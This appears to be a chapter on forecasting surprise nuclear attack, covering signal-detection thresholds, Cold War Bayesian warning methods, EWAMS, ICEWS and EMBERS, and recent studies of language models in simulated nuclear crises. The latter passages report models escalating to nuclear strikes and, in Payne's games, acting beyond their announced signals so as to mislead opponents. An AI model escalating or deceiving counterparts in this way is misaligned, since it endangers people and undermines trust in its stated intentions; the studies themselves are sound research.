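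Accuracy is a poor guide to whether the threshold is right. A system that never raised the alarm would be correct in 9,999 months out of 10,000 but would miss the one in which an attack was planned. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, simulated a less extreme case in which false alarms were penalised more heavily than misses. The threshold with the best overall results was right 82 per cent of the time, while a threshold chosen for accuracy was right 84 per cent of the time but did worse once the penalties were counted.

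### When the response can start the war

In the formula, the harm from a false alarm is fixed, but in a nuclear crisis it depends on what the government does next. If the government sends bombers into the air, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the other side misreads this and starts a war as harmful as the feared attack, the threshold rises to about 1 per cent and the 0.9 per cent warning no longer justifies the response. This holds even on the generous assumption that sending up the bombers would prevent all the harm from a real attack.

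Pre-emption requires far more certainty. Suppose that a surprise attack would do 100 units of harm and that a war begun by striking first would do 80. Striking first leads to 80 units of harm whether or not the warning was true, so a government should do it only if it thinks an attack is more than 80 per cent likely. It would also need to be confident that striking first would reduce the damage.

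A more serious problem is that p may change when the government acts. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, illustrates this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) with a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he fears that the other will. Schelling wanted to know whether such fears could grow between two perfectly rational players.

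In his basic model they do not. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, suffering one is worth −*h*, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has some known chance of attacking irrationally. Striking first is worthwhile only if the other side's chance of attacking is above 1 − *h*. When *h* is 0.5, this threshold is 50 per cent. If both sides have a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, neither has a reason to strike first, and each knows that the other has none. If the chance is above the threshold, both attack at once.

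In Schelling's model, the fears can grow when both sides have imperfect warning systems. A side that feels threatened lowers its threshold to avoid missing an attack, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. This puts its opponent in more danger, so the opponent lowers its threshold too. Depending on the numbers, the thresholds either settle or keep falling. Even if the thresholds settle, both sides are worse off than if they had kept them higher. If both sides were equally likely to attack deliberately and had to have identical systems, their best enforceable agreement would be to have no warning system.

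That result depends on the model's assumption that an alarm leads to an attack, and nobody has shown that a RYAN alarm would have led to one. But the model shows why better vigilance on each side can make both sides less safe.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed a method that takes some account of this. Analysts would give each explanation of an adversary's behaviour two weights, one for how likely it was and one for the danger of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 they might have thought that Soviet talk of war was probably propaganda or part of a power struggle in Moscow, but they should still have seen that dismissing Soviet fear would be far more dangerous if it was real. Here, taking the worst explanation seriously meant doing less, as Perroots had advised during Able Archer, because the danger was a frightened opponent.

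### What machine learning cannot repair

A machine-learning system estimates probabilities from past examples. Swets and colleagues describe how doctors could set a threshold for glaucoma, an eye disease, by measuring the eye pressure of many people and finding out who later developed the disease. No country has launched a surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed rival, so a strategic warning system has no examples of such an attack to learn from.

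The missing cases affect only one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. Developers can learn from decades of ordinary months how often a pattern appears when no attack is coming. But they can no more learn how often it appears before a nuclear attack than the KGB's analysts could, so the 90 per cent in the first example would always be a guess. They can use evidence from other attacks, such as Pearl Harbor or the invasion of South Korea, but those attackers had to move fleets and armies, while much of a nuclear force is kept ready to fire.

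Better knowledge of ordinary months would still help a great deal. If a system learned to recognise exercises and cut its false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while still detecting 90 per cent of real preparations, the chance of an attack after a warning would be 8 per cent instead of 0.9 per cent. It could also learn which signs tend to appear together and avoid counting one exercise twenty times. But this works only while new exercises resemble old ones. A system trained on earlier years might well have marked NATO's new messages of 1983 as abnormal. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) describes the same weakness in military AI generally, which can perform very well on familiar data but fail when a real conflict produces new patterns.

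Computer security is partly comparable, because defenders also search for rare attacks among mostly harmless events. They have far more data, with tens of thousands of events a second in a large company. Even so, according to *On the use of neurosymbolic AI for defending against cyber attacks* (2024), they usually don't know which events were malicious, and systems that flag anything abnormal often raise many false alerts. Researchers can create artificial attacks for training, but good results on artificial data tend not to carry over to real networks. A nuclear warning system trained on war games would face the same risk, and the games would also reflect their designers' beliefs about how a war starts.

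The case for AI is stronger in tactical warning. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports the argument that AI could reduce both false alarms and misses in nuclear early warning, because it can process huge amounts of data quickly. Developers have examples of what a launch looks like, because satellites have observed many real missile tests and space launches, but nobody has comparable examples of a government deciding to begin a nuclear war.

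The same shortage makes it impossible to check a system's stated probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. No nuclear-armed country has launched a surprise nuclear attack on another in the roughly 930 months since August 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power. If the risk had been a constant 1 in 10,000 a month, the chance of no attack in that time would be 91 per cent, and at 1 in 1,000 it would still be about 40 per cent. The record is strong evidence against a risk as high as 1 in 100 a month, but it barely helps to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

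Developers can check a system's calibration on more common events, such as border clashes and invasions. Good results would justify some trust in its general judgement, but they would not show whether its estimate of 1 in 1,000 for a nuclear attack should have been 1 in 10,000.

### The case for using numbers anyway

Zlotnick defends Bayes' rule by pointing out that intelligence officers have to judge the chance of an attack whether or not they write down a number. Analysts who work without the rule also have to deal with linked signs, old evidence and unreliable sources, and their disagreements are just as serious when words such as "likely" hide them. He cites psychological research suggesting that people are better at judging single pieces of evidence than at combining many, which would make it sensible to leave the combining to a formula.

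Good evidence for this comes from fields where many outcomes are known. Swets and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians at a psychiatric emergency department did no better than chance at predicting which female patients would become violent within six months. A statistical rule based on 12 measurements did much better with offenders leaving a secure hospital. Of those rated high risk, 55 per cent committed a new violent offence, compared with 19 per cent of those rated low risk. But researchers could build and test that rule because they knew what had happened to earlier patients.

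The evidence from intelligence work is encouraging but limited. Each week in the 1969 experiment, the six analysts estimated the chance of war directly and also judged how likely each new event would be with and without an attack. The organisers used Bayes' rule to calculate a second estimate from these judgments. For five of the six analysts, the calculated estimate was always lower than the direct one. The Soviet Union did not attack, so this result counts in the method's favour, but any method that lowered every estimate would have passed the same test. Fisk accepts that the experiment did not prove the method better at forecasting.

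Between 1974 and 1976, Schweitzer's office used the method for regular reports on Vietnam, the Sino-Soviet border and the Middle East. The calculations moved towards "no hostilities" sooner than the analysts' intuition did, but again no war broke out to test them properly. He also found that analysts occasionally chose their numbers to steer the result when the chart named the analyst behind each line. His office removed the names and gave the analysts a separate chart for their hunches.

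An older survey suggests that experts' numerical estimates of the risk of war can be informative. In 1937 Frank Klingberg asked 220 people with knowledge of world affairs to rate the chance of war within ten years between 88 pairs of countries. Schweitzer reports that their ratings closely matched how countries lined up in the Second World War and the order in which they entered it. But judging tensions that were already visible in 1937, over a period of years, is much easier than telling whether an attack will come this month.

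The best-supported benefit of a written calculation is that it shows where people disagree. Before the 1969 experiment, analysts accused each other of ignoring important facts, and nobody could check because there was no record of what each had considered. Afterwards, Fisk could see that one analyst had treated Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another had treated it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

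## Systems built to forecast attacks, from the 1970s to 2026

The CIA's 1969 trial was an early step in a long American effort to base warnings on numbers and computers. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, was forecasting crises from newspaper reports before the KGB announced RYAN, and it tried again with far more data in 2007. The later systems forecast rebellions, unrest and international crises, some of them well. Of the projects described here, only the 1969 trial involved estimating the chance of a nuclear attack.

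### Estimates by analysts

Fisk sometimes describes the feared event in that trial as a Soviet attempt to destroy China's young nuclear programme and sometimes as a nuclear attack on China. A conventional raid on the nuclear sites would fit only the first description, so the six analysts may have been estimating the chances of different events. They also disagreed about whether some of the reported events had happened, and each analyst gave a probability that they had.

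By the mid-1970s the CIA was using the method routinely. For the Middle East reports that Schweitzer describes, analysts submitted every relevant item they had seen since the last report, and a coordinator merged the lists. The analysts then rated the items against four possibilities: that nobody planned major hostilities within 30 days, that Syria planned to attack Israel, that Israel planned to attack an Arab state, or that Egypt planned to abandon its disengagement agreement. They generally gave the first possibility a starting probability of 70 to 95 per cent. To keep old evidence from accumulating, the office recalculated each estimate from a fixed span of recent items.

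The reports were at least three days old when readers received them, and Schweitzer thought the procedure was too cumbersome for a crisis. The estimates were also hard to check because they concerned plans. A month without an attack did not prove a high estimate wrong, since a government might have planned an attack and called it off.

Analysts also used the formula to identify the type of unit in photographs of military sites, which Schweitzer considered an ideal use. They might estimate that a group of ten tanks would appear in 90 per cent of motorised rifle battalions but only 10 per cent of infantry units. At first these figures were expert guesses, but the analysts later supplemented them with a study of known units. Nobody could do the same for war in the Middle East, because past cases were few and ambiguous.

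The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, tried a simpler use of numbers. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the idea to two of the agency's directors, who wanted analysts to state chances in percentages, as weather forecasters do. In January 1976 the agency began adding percentages to selected judgments, with a letter to show the analyst's confidence in the sources. It then surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. From July 1976 until at least August 1977, the agency gave percentages for all major judgments in one of its regular series.

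The survey showed that readers found the numbers useful, but not that the numbers were accurate. The agency could have checked its percentages for common events against what happened, but it could not have done this for a major war.

### Counting events in the newspapers

DARPA's crisis programme, which began in 1973, tried to rely less on analysts' intuition. According to a 1980 article in the Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Reviews*, this was because a contractor, CACI, had found that American intelligence failed to anticipate more than 47 per cent of the crises between 1945 and 1975. It had a week's notice or less for almost half of those it did anticipate, and its record had become worse after 1965.

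The programme's main warning project was the Early Warning and Monitoring System (EWAMS). According to *Users Guide to the Early Warning and Monitoring System* (Davies and Bell, 1978), EWAMS grew out of a 1976 demonstration that covered nine countries. By 1978 it covered every country in the world and gave monthly estimates of the chance of a crisis.

EWAMS used public news. Researchers turned each report into a record of who had done what to whom, and when, using a list of 62 kinds of event. Some were cooperative, such as a visit or a promise of aid, and others were conflictual, such as a threat or a battle. The largest database held 110,000 events from the *New York Times* since 1966. For any two countries, the computer then calculated a tension score:

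tension = (conflictual events ÷ all events) × (1 − 1 ÷ all events) × 100

If 20 of 70 events were conflictual, the score was about 28. The second bracket lowered the score when there were few events, so that one or two angry statements would not look like a crisis. But it also gave two countries a tension score of zero if the only recorded event between them was a surprise attack. The formula gave a denunciation as much weight as a battle. The list of events put mobilisations, military exercises and displays of force under a single code, so EWAMS would have recorded a NATO exercise and a real NATO mobilisation as the same kind of event.

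EWAMS was well ahead of RYAN in one respect, because its computer compared each score with the normal level for that pair of countries. A hostile week between two old enemies therefore did not automatically count as a warning. The KGB's officers had no record of how many lit windows were normal when they began counting them in London.

The computer turned these comparisons into probabilities by searching for similar scores before past crises. The example in *Naval Research Reviews*, read literally, gets this calculation wrong. In it, an unusually high conflict score today means a 75 per cent chance of a crisis because 75 per cent of past crises had occurred within 30 days of similar scores. Suppose there had been 20 crises, 15 of them preceded by high scores, and equally high scores had also appeared in 85 months without a crisis. Only 15 out of 100 high scores would then have been followed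 by a crisis. The system did store scores from quiet periods, so its designers may have done the correct calculation and described it badly.

The choice of newspaper also affected the results. In a demonstration for 1 August 1979, the computer listed the ten countries and organisations with the most conflictual events in the previous three months. When the demonstrators switched from the *New York Times* to the *Manchester Guardian*, the United Kingdom appeared on the list. The user removed it, along with Rhodesia, and the computer checked the 28 pairs among the remaining eight. Nine pairs passed the threshold for monitoring, but only Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization passed the higher threshold for a warning.

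The article gives no accuracy figure for these forecasts. Its most detailed example is Uganda and Tanzania in October and November 1978, when the tension score was above 50 in six of the eight weeks. But Ugandan troops invaded Tanzania during those weeks, so part of the score reflected the war itself.

Analysts at the DIA's warning centre could use EWAMS over a telephone line, and DARPA also transferred it to the Naval Postgraduate School and the CIA's research office. DARPA expected to end the programme in the 1981 fiscal year, just as the KGB was starting RYAN. EWAMS was already working and drew on public news, whereas the KGB had only plans for a computer to sort the secret reports from its residencies.

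### Programmed Soviet and American leaders

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, tried to model the adversary's decisions instead of counting its actions. *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) describes automated war games in which computer programs replaced teams of human players. A Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union, a Blue Agent for the United States, and a third agent for other countries. RAND did the work for the Defense Nuclear Agency, and Davis and Winnefeld name the Pentagon's director of net assessment as its supporter.

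The agents followed rules that people could read and a computer could run. The rules formed a hierarchy, from the national leadership down to commanders in each theatre of war (Schwabe, 1985, *Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models*). An invented example is: "If the enemy has dispersed its bombers and the leadership expects an attack within a day, then raise the readiness of all missile forces." A separate model calculated what happened to the armies and weapons, and the agents responded to the new situation.

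These programs described how an imaginary war might unfold but did not estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would attack in a given month. They were useful because they made assumptions visible. Davis (1989), in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, reports that writing down precise rules could change basic ideas about how a conflict would escalate or calm down. An analyst could also give Red a different strategy and rerun the same war. Davis thought the method had "enormous, even revolutionary, potential".

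But the rules for Red came from American specialists, who had no US-Soviet war to check them against. If they misunderstood Soviet leaders, the Red Agent would consistently repeat the mistake. VRYAN had a similar weakness, because its warning depended on a Soviet belief about how a superior United States would behave. RAND's approach at least let analysts try several versions of the adversary.

Attempts to simulate leaders continued after the Cold War. NSI's *Geopolitical risk analysis portfolio project* describes the contractor's work on COMPOEX, a program for projecting how groups of leaders would make decisions and respond to outside pressure. Like the earlier simulations, COMPOEX was a way to explore possible reactions, and the contractor's description is not evidence that its projections were right.

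### ICEWS and its five kinds of crisis

DARPA returned to coded news in 2007 with the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS). Ward, Metternich and colleagues built some of its statistical models at Duke University, as part of a project that Lockheed Martin coordinated, and described them in *Stepping into the Future* (2012). The models forecast rebellion, insurgency, ethnic violence, domestic crisis and international crisis up to three months ahead for each of 29 countries in Asia, the Pacific and the Indian Ocean.

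A program coded events from more than 200 news sources. In informal checks by human graders, the share of events it coded correctly had risen from 50 to over 70 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for the best human coders. The researchers added data that changed more slowly than the news, covering income, elections, trade, refugees and the ethnic groups each government excluded from power.

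The computer estimated the weights from past months in which each kind of crisis had or had not occurred, whereas the KGB's specialists had chosen theirs themselves. The same sign could have different weights in different countries. Hostile words between a government and its opponents, for example, made rebellion more likely where one or two ethnic groups were excluded from power, but had almost no effect where no group was excluded.

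The researchers tested the models on months they had not used to estimate the weights. They scored each model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen crisis month a higher risk than a randomly chosen quiet month. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The five models scored between 0.92 and 0.98, and the one for international crises scored highest.

Earlier results for ICEWS as a whole look much weaker. KDnuggets' *Pentagon's Prediction Software Didn't Spot Egypt Unrest* (2011) quotes figures from an article by Sean O'Brien, who managed the programme at DARPA. ICEWS modellers forecast 4 of 16 rebellions, upheavals and outbreaks of ethnic violence in the correct quarter, and 9 in the correct year. These figures are compatible with a high AUC, because a model can rank dangerous countries above safe ones and still be wrong about when trouble will start.

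The complaint that ICEWS missed the uprising in Egypt was less fair, because the project covered only Asia at the time (Predictive Heuristics, *Prediction versus Explanation*, 2013). A later version, funded by the Office of Naval Research, extended the method to the whole world.

### Continuing wars and new ones

Much of the success of such models comes from conflicts that are already under way. The Duke team tested its insurgency model by forecasting the first three months of 2011 with data that had not existed when it built the model. The model gave the highest risks to the Philippines and India, and both had insurgencies in those months. But both had been fighting insurgents for years, so a forecaster who expected the wars to continue would also have been right.

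The errors in that test included a false alarm for Nepal and a low forecast for Cambodia, where one insurgent event was recorded. Ward and colleagues suspect that this event was part of a border clash with Thailand. If so, the coding program mistook fighting between two states for an insurgency, and the forecast was more accurate than the record used to judge it.

Forecasting the start of a war is much harder. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) applied a famous statistical model of civil war to the years 2000 to 2009. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin had built the model to explain wars, not to forecast them. Thirty-three civil wars began in that period. With an alarm threshold of 50 per cent, the model predicted two of them and gave no false alarms. At 10 per cent it predicted 15 but gave 256 false alarms, so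 about 95 per cent of its alarms were wrong.

The Fearon and Laitin model relied mainly on conditions that change slowly, such as national income. Ward and colleagues argue that forecasters should also include what governments and their opponents are doing, such as protests, threats and killings. This resembles the difference between VRYAN and RYAN. A country's income, like its share of world power, changes too slowly to explain why a war starts in one month and not the next. Behaviour can change quickly enough, but it is useful for forecasting only if observers can see it and know what it means.

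Their own model, which combined both kinds of information, fitted the record well, but it predicted whether a conflict was occurring in a given month, which is easier than predicting when one will begin. They also warn that researchers who keep adjusting a model until it does well on the same test data can overestimate its accuracy, even if they never used those data to set its weights. Their remedy is to test the finished model on events that happen afterwards.

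### Daily alerts and claimed successes

EMBERS, another American system, forecast civil unrest and made many more predictions. According to Goodman's *The EMBERS Project Can Predict the Future With Twitter*, the automated system used public data and sent out 45 to 50 alerts a day. Each alert gave a date, a place, the group involved, the reason for the unrest and a level of confidence. The system began in Latin America, where it monitored 20 countries, and later expanded into the Middle East and North Africa.

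Goodman credits EMBERS with forecasting Paraguay's presidential impeachment in 2012, Brazilian protests over the World Cup in 2013, and violent demonstrations by Venezuelan students in 2014. These are impressive examples, but at the rate it issued alerts, the system would produce more than 16,000 a year. A fair assessment would require knowing how many of the other alerts were wrong and how many protests had no alert. Each alert gave a date and a place, so developers could find this out quickly, which is a great advantage of forecasting common events.

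Supporters of ICEWS also count the Paraguay case as a success. According to AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, analysts forecast three months ahead that the country might have a domestic political crisis. That is less specific than forecasting an impeachment, and a system that monitors many countries will be right about some of them by luck. Lockheed Martin's *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)*, the contractor's own description, calls the system "comprehensive" and "validated", but those labels mean little without figures for missed crises and false alarms.

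In a competition described by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), researchers had the harder task of predicting changes in the number of deaths from conflict, so they could not succeed just by expecting each war to continue as before. Some models still did better than a simple baseline. This is good evidence that escalation is partly predictable, at least in conflicts that produce regular data on deaths.

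### Where the numbers come from

The methods differ mainly in who or what decides how much a sign counts. In VRYAN, specialists chose fixed weights, and no outcome could prove them wrong. The CIA's analysts judged each new item separately, which let them consider its context but made the result depend on their opinions. EWAMS looked up what had happened after similar scores. ICEWS learned its weights from past crises, so its developers could test them on later ones.

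Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and can analyse a speech or a report without a fixed list of event types. Such a model could use the rest of an article to tell an exercise from a mobilisation, which was impossible with EWAMS's single code. It could also detect that ten newspapers were repeating one story.

A user of EWAMS could trace a probability to a set of past crises, and a user of ICEWS could look up the weight of each factor. Someone who asks a language model directly for the chance of an attack and is told "5 per cent" has no similar calculation to inspect. Developers can reduce this problem by using the language model only to code events and having a separate statistical model make the forecast. They can then check the coding against human coding and the forecasts against what happened.

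Even perfect coding, however, would not supply the missing examples of a surprise nuclear attack.

### Why good scores do not carry over to nuclear attack

An AUC of 0.98 still allows many false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a system ranked months by the risk of nuclear attack as accurately as ICEWS ranked them by the risk of international crisis, and only 1 month in 10,000 was dangerous. On average, about 2 per cent of the quiet months, or 200 of them, would rank above the dangerous one. A threshold low enough to catch that month would therefore also produce about 200 false alarms.

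Nobody has shown that such a system would rank nuclear danger equally well. PRIO found that conflicts tend to recur and to cluster in particular regions, and that models using these patterns did especially well, even with few other facts. But there is no series of nuclear attacks from which a model could learn such patterns, and the country most likely to launch one might have been at peace with its target for decades.

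An attack is also harder to forecast from public events when only a few people make the decision. Thousands of people take part in a rebellion, and journalists can report much of the protesting, recruiting and fighting that many of them do before it becomes a civil war. The few Soviet leaders who could authorise nuclear weapons could have decided to attack without producing any public event. They might also have made friendly statements to hide the decision, and those statements would have lowered the tension score in EWAMS.

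Crisis forecasts could still help indirectly with nuclear warning. If a nuclear war grew out of a political crisis, as Soviet planners expected, governments could use these forecasts to see months ahead where the danger might arise. Diplomats could act on the warning, and analysts could start from a higher estimate of the risk for those countries. But almost all crises end without the use of nuclear weapons, and the forecasts would not show which crisis would be the exception. They would be least useful for detecting the kind of attack RYAN was meant to detect, a surprise attack without a crisis.

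### Military use by 2026

The table separates systems that people used from those they only tested or proposed. "Fielded" means that an organisation used the system in its regular work, not that its forecasts were accurate.

| System | What it produced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CIA Bayesian reports, 1974–1976 | Chance that a country planned hostilities, from analysts' ratings | Fielded |
| EWAMS, 1970s to about 1981 | Monthly chance of a crisis, from coded news | Tested with intelligence users |
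| RAND's Red and Blue Agents, 1980s | The course of a simulated war | Research tool, not a warning system |
| ICEWS, from 2007 | Monthly risk of five kinds of crisis | Tested at military commands, with parts moving into regular use |
| EMBERS, 2010s | Daily alerts about civil unrest | Fielded |
| EU conflict early warning | Risk of violent conflict, for civilian prevention | Fielded |
| Chinese geopolitical platform, by 2020 | Predictions and recommended foreign policies | Developed, extent of use unclear |
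| AI for nuclear early warning, 2025 | Fewer false alarms and missed launches | Proposed |

DARPA's ICEWS programme, which Parus Analytics dates from 2007 to 2015, came closest to the organisation that commands American nuclear forces. The US military tested it at its Pacific and Southern commands in 2010 and 2011. By April 2012, according to Ward and colleagues, Lockheed Martin was moving many of its components into a planning and analysis network at US Strategic Command. This documented link between AI-style crisis forecasting and a nuclear headquarters is limited, because the components forecast rebellions and other crises, and the team's account does not connect them with nuclear alerts or launch decisions.

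Mistakes are less dangerous in the European Union's use of conflict forecasting. A warning can lead to mediation, other diplomacy or economic aid, according to a policy brief on the EU's early warning system by its security research institute, EUISS (2024). If the forecast is wrong, the EU may have sent mediators to a country that did not need them. The institute still cautions against "excessive faith" in data-driven forecasts and stresses that officials must eventually make a political decision.

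There is much less public evidence about AI for strategic nuclear warning. The argument for AI reported in *Out of the Loop Again* is about tactical warning, and no published result for the systems in the table shows that AI can detect a decision to attack.

Brookings' *Uncomfortable Ground Truths* (2020) describes a Chinese "geopolitical environment and prediction platform" that predicts events and recommends courses of action to support China's foreign policy. This suggests an interest in automated political forecasting, but it is not evidence that China has a computer that watches for an American nuclear strike. Even less public detail is available about Russian systems, and the history of RYAN is not evidence that Russia runs a successor today.

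Brookings also describes American systems that use AI to suggest courses of action to commanders during a conflict. A system that both forecast an attack and recommended a response would go further than RYAN, in which KGB officers reported possible signs of an attack to Moscow and people there decided what the signs meant and what to do about them. Such a system could give a commander a mistaken forecast together with a plan for acting on it.

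## How well language models read an opponent's intentions

An official can now ask a language model in plain words whether an adversary is planning an attack. The closest tests of how well it would answer are simulated crises in which one model has to predict another's next move. Researchers have also questioned models about a real war as it began, and compared the models' forecasts of ordinary world events with those of skilled people.

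Early simulations mostly measured how aggressively models acted, not how well they read each other's intentions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 simulation by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which models playing invented countries mostly escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

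In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model had to write down a forecast of its opponent's next move. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model also played a copy of itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns.

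On each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own skill at forecasting. It then predicted the opponent's next action. Finally, it chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, and each then saw what the other had done.

The models chose among 30 described options, ranging from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a number that the models could not see. Large military exercises were 40, an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration was 125, a limited nuclear strike was 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. The side that chose the action with the higher number generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

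| Model | Average error, in points | Average tendency | Within 50 points | 200 or more points too low | Games in which it reached 450 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | Overestimated the opponent by 6 | 66% | 6% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | Underestimated the opponent by 43 | 59% | 11% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | Overestimated the opponent by 55 | 51% | 8% | 79% |

The last column includes threats to destroy cities as well as actual strikes, because those threats rank above a limited strike on Payne's scale.

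Payne considers the models generally accurate, but his scale makes this hard to judge. Everything from pulling back all forces to all-out conventional war lies between 0 and 100, and Payne counts a forecast as exact if it is within 50 points. A model that forecast sanctions (30) would be counted as exact even if its opponent launched a ground offensive (70). He also doesn't compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move. Claude forecast better than Gemini, but the figures don't show whether either forecast well.

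The conditions were also unusually favourable for prediction. After every turn the models received feedback on whether they had been right, and they had a record of the opponent's signals and actions over the previous five turns. By contrast, an analyst watching for a surprise nuclear attack has no earlier attacks to learn from.

Claude was the most accurate forecaster and also reached the nuclear levels most often, so misreading the opponent was not the only cause of escalation. Payne suggests that Gemini may have responded aggressively because it tended to expect too much aggression, a danger people usually associate with RYAN. The models also misjudged the effects of their own moves. They often justified a nuclear threat or strike as a way to make the other side back down, but opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

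### Opponents that changed their behaviour

Some of the worst errors came when an opponent changed its usual behaviour. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game to both rivals. With a deadline, its average action rose from 78 points to 200, and it won six of eight games.

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly made threats without carrying them out. On turn 19 of 20, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but still forecast only a nuclear threat. Claude made a similar mistake when it was winning on turn 11 of 12. It took an earlier empty threat as a sign of weak resolve and predicted a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won.

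People feared that RYAN's officers would see an attack that was not coming. These models made the opposite error, forecasting restraint despite signs of danger. That error is just as serious for strategic warning, because a country that launches a surprise attack has usually not behaved that way before.

Payne gives no overall rate for misread signals, but Claude's behaviour shows how a model could mislead its opponents. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its actions between 200 and 500 points went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see this in the record of recent turns but did not adapt.

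Payne also added accidents, which randomly replaced a nuclear-level action with a more violent one. Only the side that had the accident was told about it. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended. In Payne's examples, the models attributed their opponents' accidents to character. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 described Claude as having a "consistent escalation bias". Accidents were rare on any one turn, so it was a reasonable first guess that a sudden escalation was deliberate, but the models' explanations went beyond that.

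A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, questions the design of the tournament's simulated accidents and how Payne interprets them. The accidents could only make an action more severe, and they caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. Those two attacks are poor evidence of what the models would choose, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions both times.

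### A briefing that assumes an attack

One of Payne's scenarios closely resembles RYAN's premise. The briefing told both players that their intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the opponent was in the final stages of preparing a massive nuclear strike. It said that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would be annihilated.

Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on GPT-5.2 by turn 4. It wrote that the window for pre-emption was closing and that its opponent's repeated warnings were cover for final preparations. By Gemini's account, GPT-5.2 was already using nuclear weapons at a lower level, so this judgement did not rest on the briefing alone. Claude, playing Gemini in the same scenario, first pulled its forces back. It wrote that another part of its instructions rated the intelligence as only moderately reliable, and that acting on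 a mistake could start the war it was meant to prevent.

A model's output can therefore cast doubt on an alarming premise, but this evidence comes from single games. Payne did not run the same game without the briefing, so the results don't show how much of Gemini's behaviour the briefing caused.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear crises, with and without extra sentences. When the sentences said that the country's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option, the share of answers choosing nuclear threats or nuclear use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models' choices did not change significantly.

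Which country the models advised mattered more. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. The researchers caution that the gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. But it suggests that a model asked about North Korea's intentions might start from a much higher estimate of the danger before considering any new evidence.

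*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more after a prompt that emphasised coercion, while a prompt that emphasised norms greatly reduced escalation. These experiments measured what models would do or recommend, so they are only indirect evidence of how a premise affects a model's reading of someone else's intentions.

### Two questions on the eve of a war

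More direct evidence comes from a study of the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel struck Iran. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave models the news articles available at 11 moments before and during the fighting. The war started after the models' training had ended, so they could not have memorised the outcome.

For 27 February, the researchers asked whether the United States was likely to strike Iran directly. The models generally identified the crisis as moving towards war. When the researchers asked separately whether the United States could prioritise sanctions or diplomacy over military action, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave much more weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks and treated the military build-up mainly as leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed closer to its first answer and gave diplomacy a substantially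 lower probability.

The models had the same articles for both questions, so the change came from what the researchers asked. A single word may explain part of the change, because it is easier to agree that a government "could" do something than that it is "likely" to. An official who asks only about signs of attack, or only about signs of peace, may get a one-sided answer from the same evidence.

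Claude's consistency looks good because war broke out the next day. Its reasoning was that such a large deployment had created its own momentum and that Washington would lose credibility by withdrawing. That argument was sensible in February 2026, but it also applies to many large deployments that end without a war. Li and colleagues chose their moments knowing that war had followed, so a model that always predicted war would have looked accurate. A fairer test would include crises that looked just as dangerous but ended without war.

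The models' analyses often considered what each government stood to gain or lose, not just its threatening speeches, and several explained why a short war in June 2025 was a poor guide to this one. The models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political signals among many countries, and strategic warning depends heavily on those signals.

### The record against skilled forecasters

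The best AI systems now predict ordinary world events about as well as very good human forecasters. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

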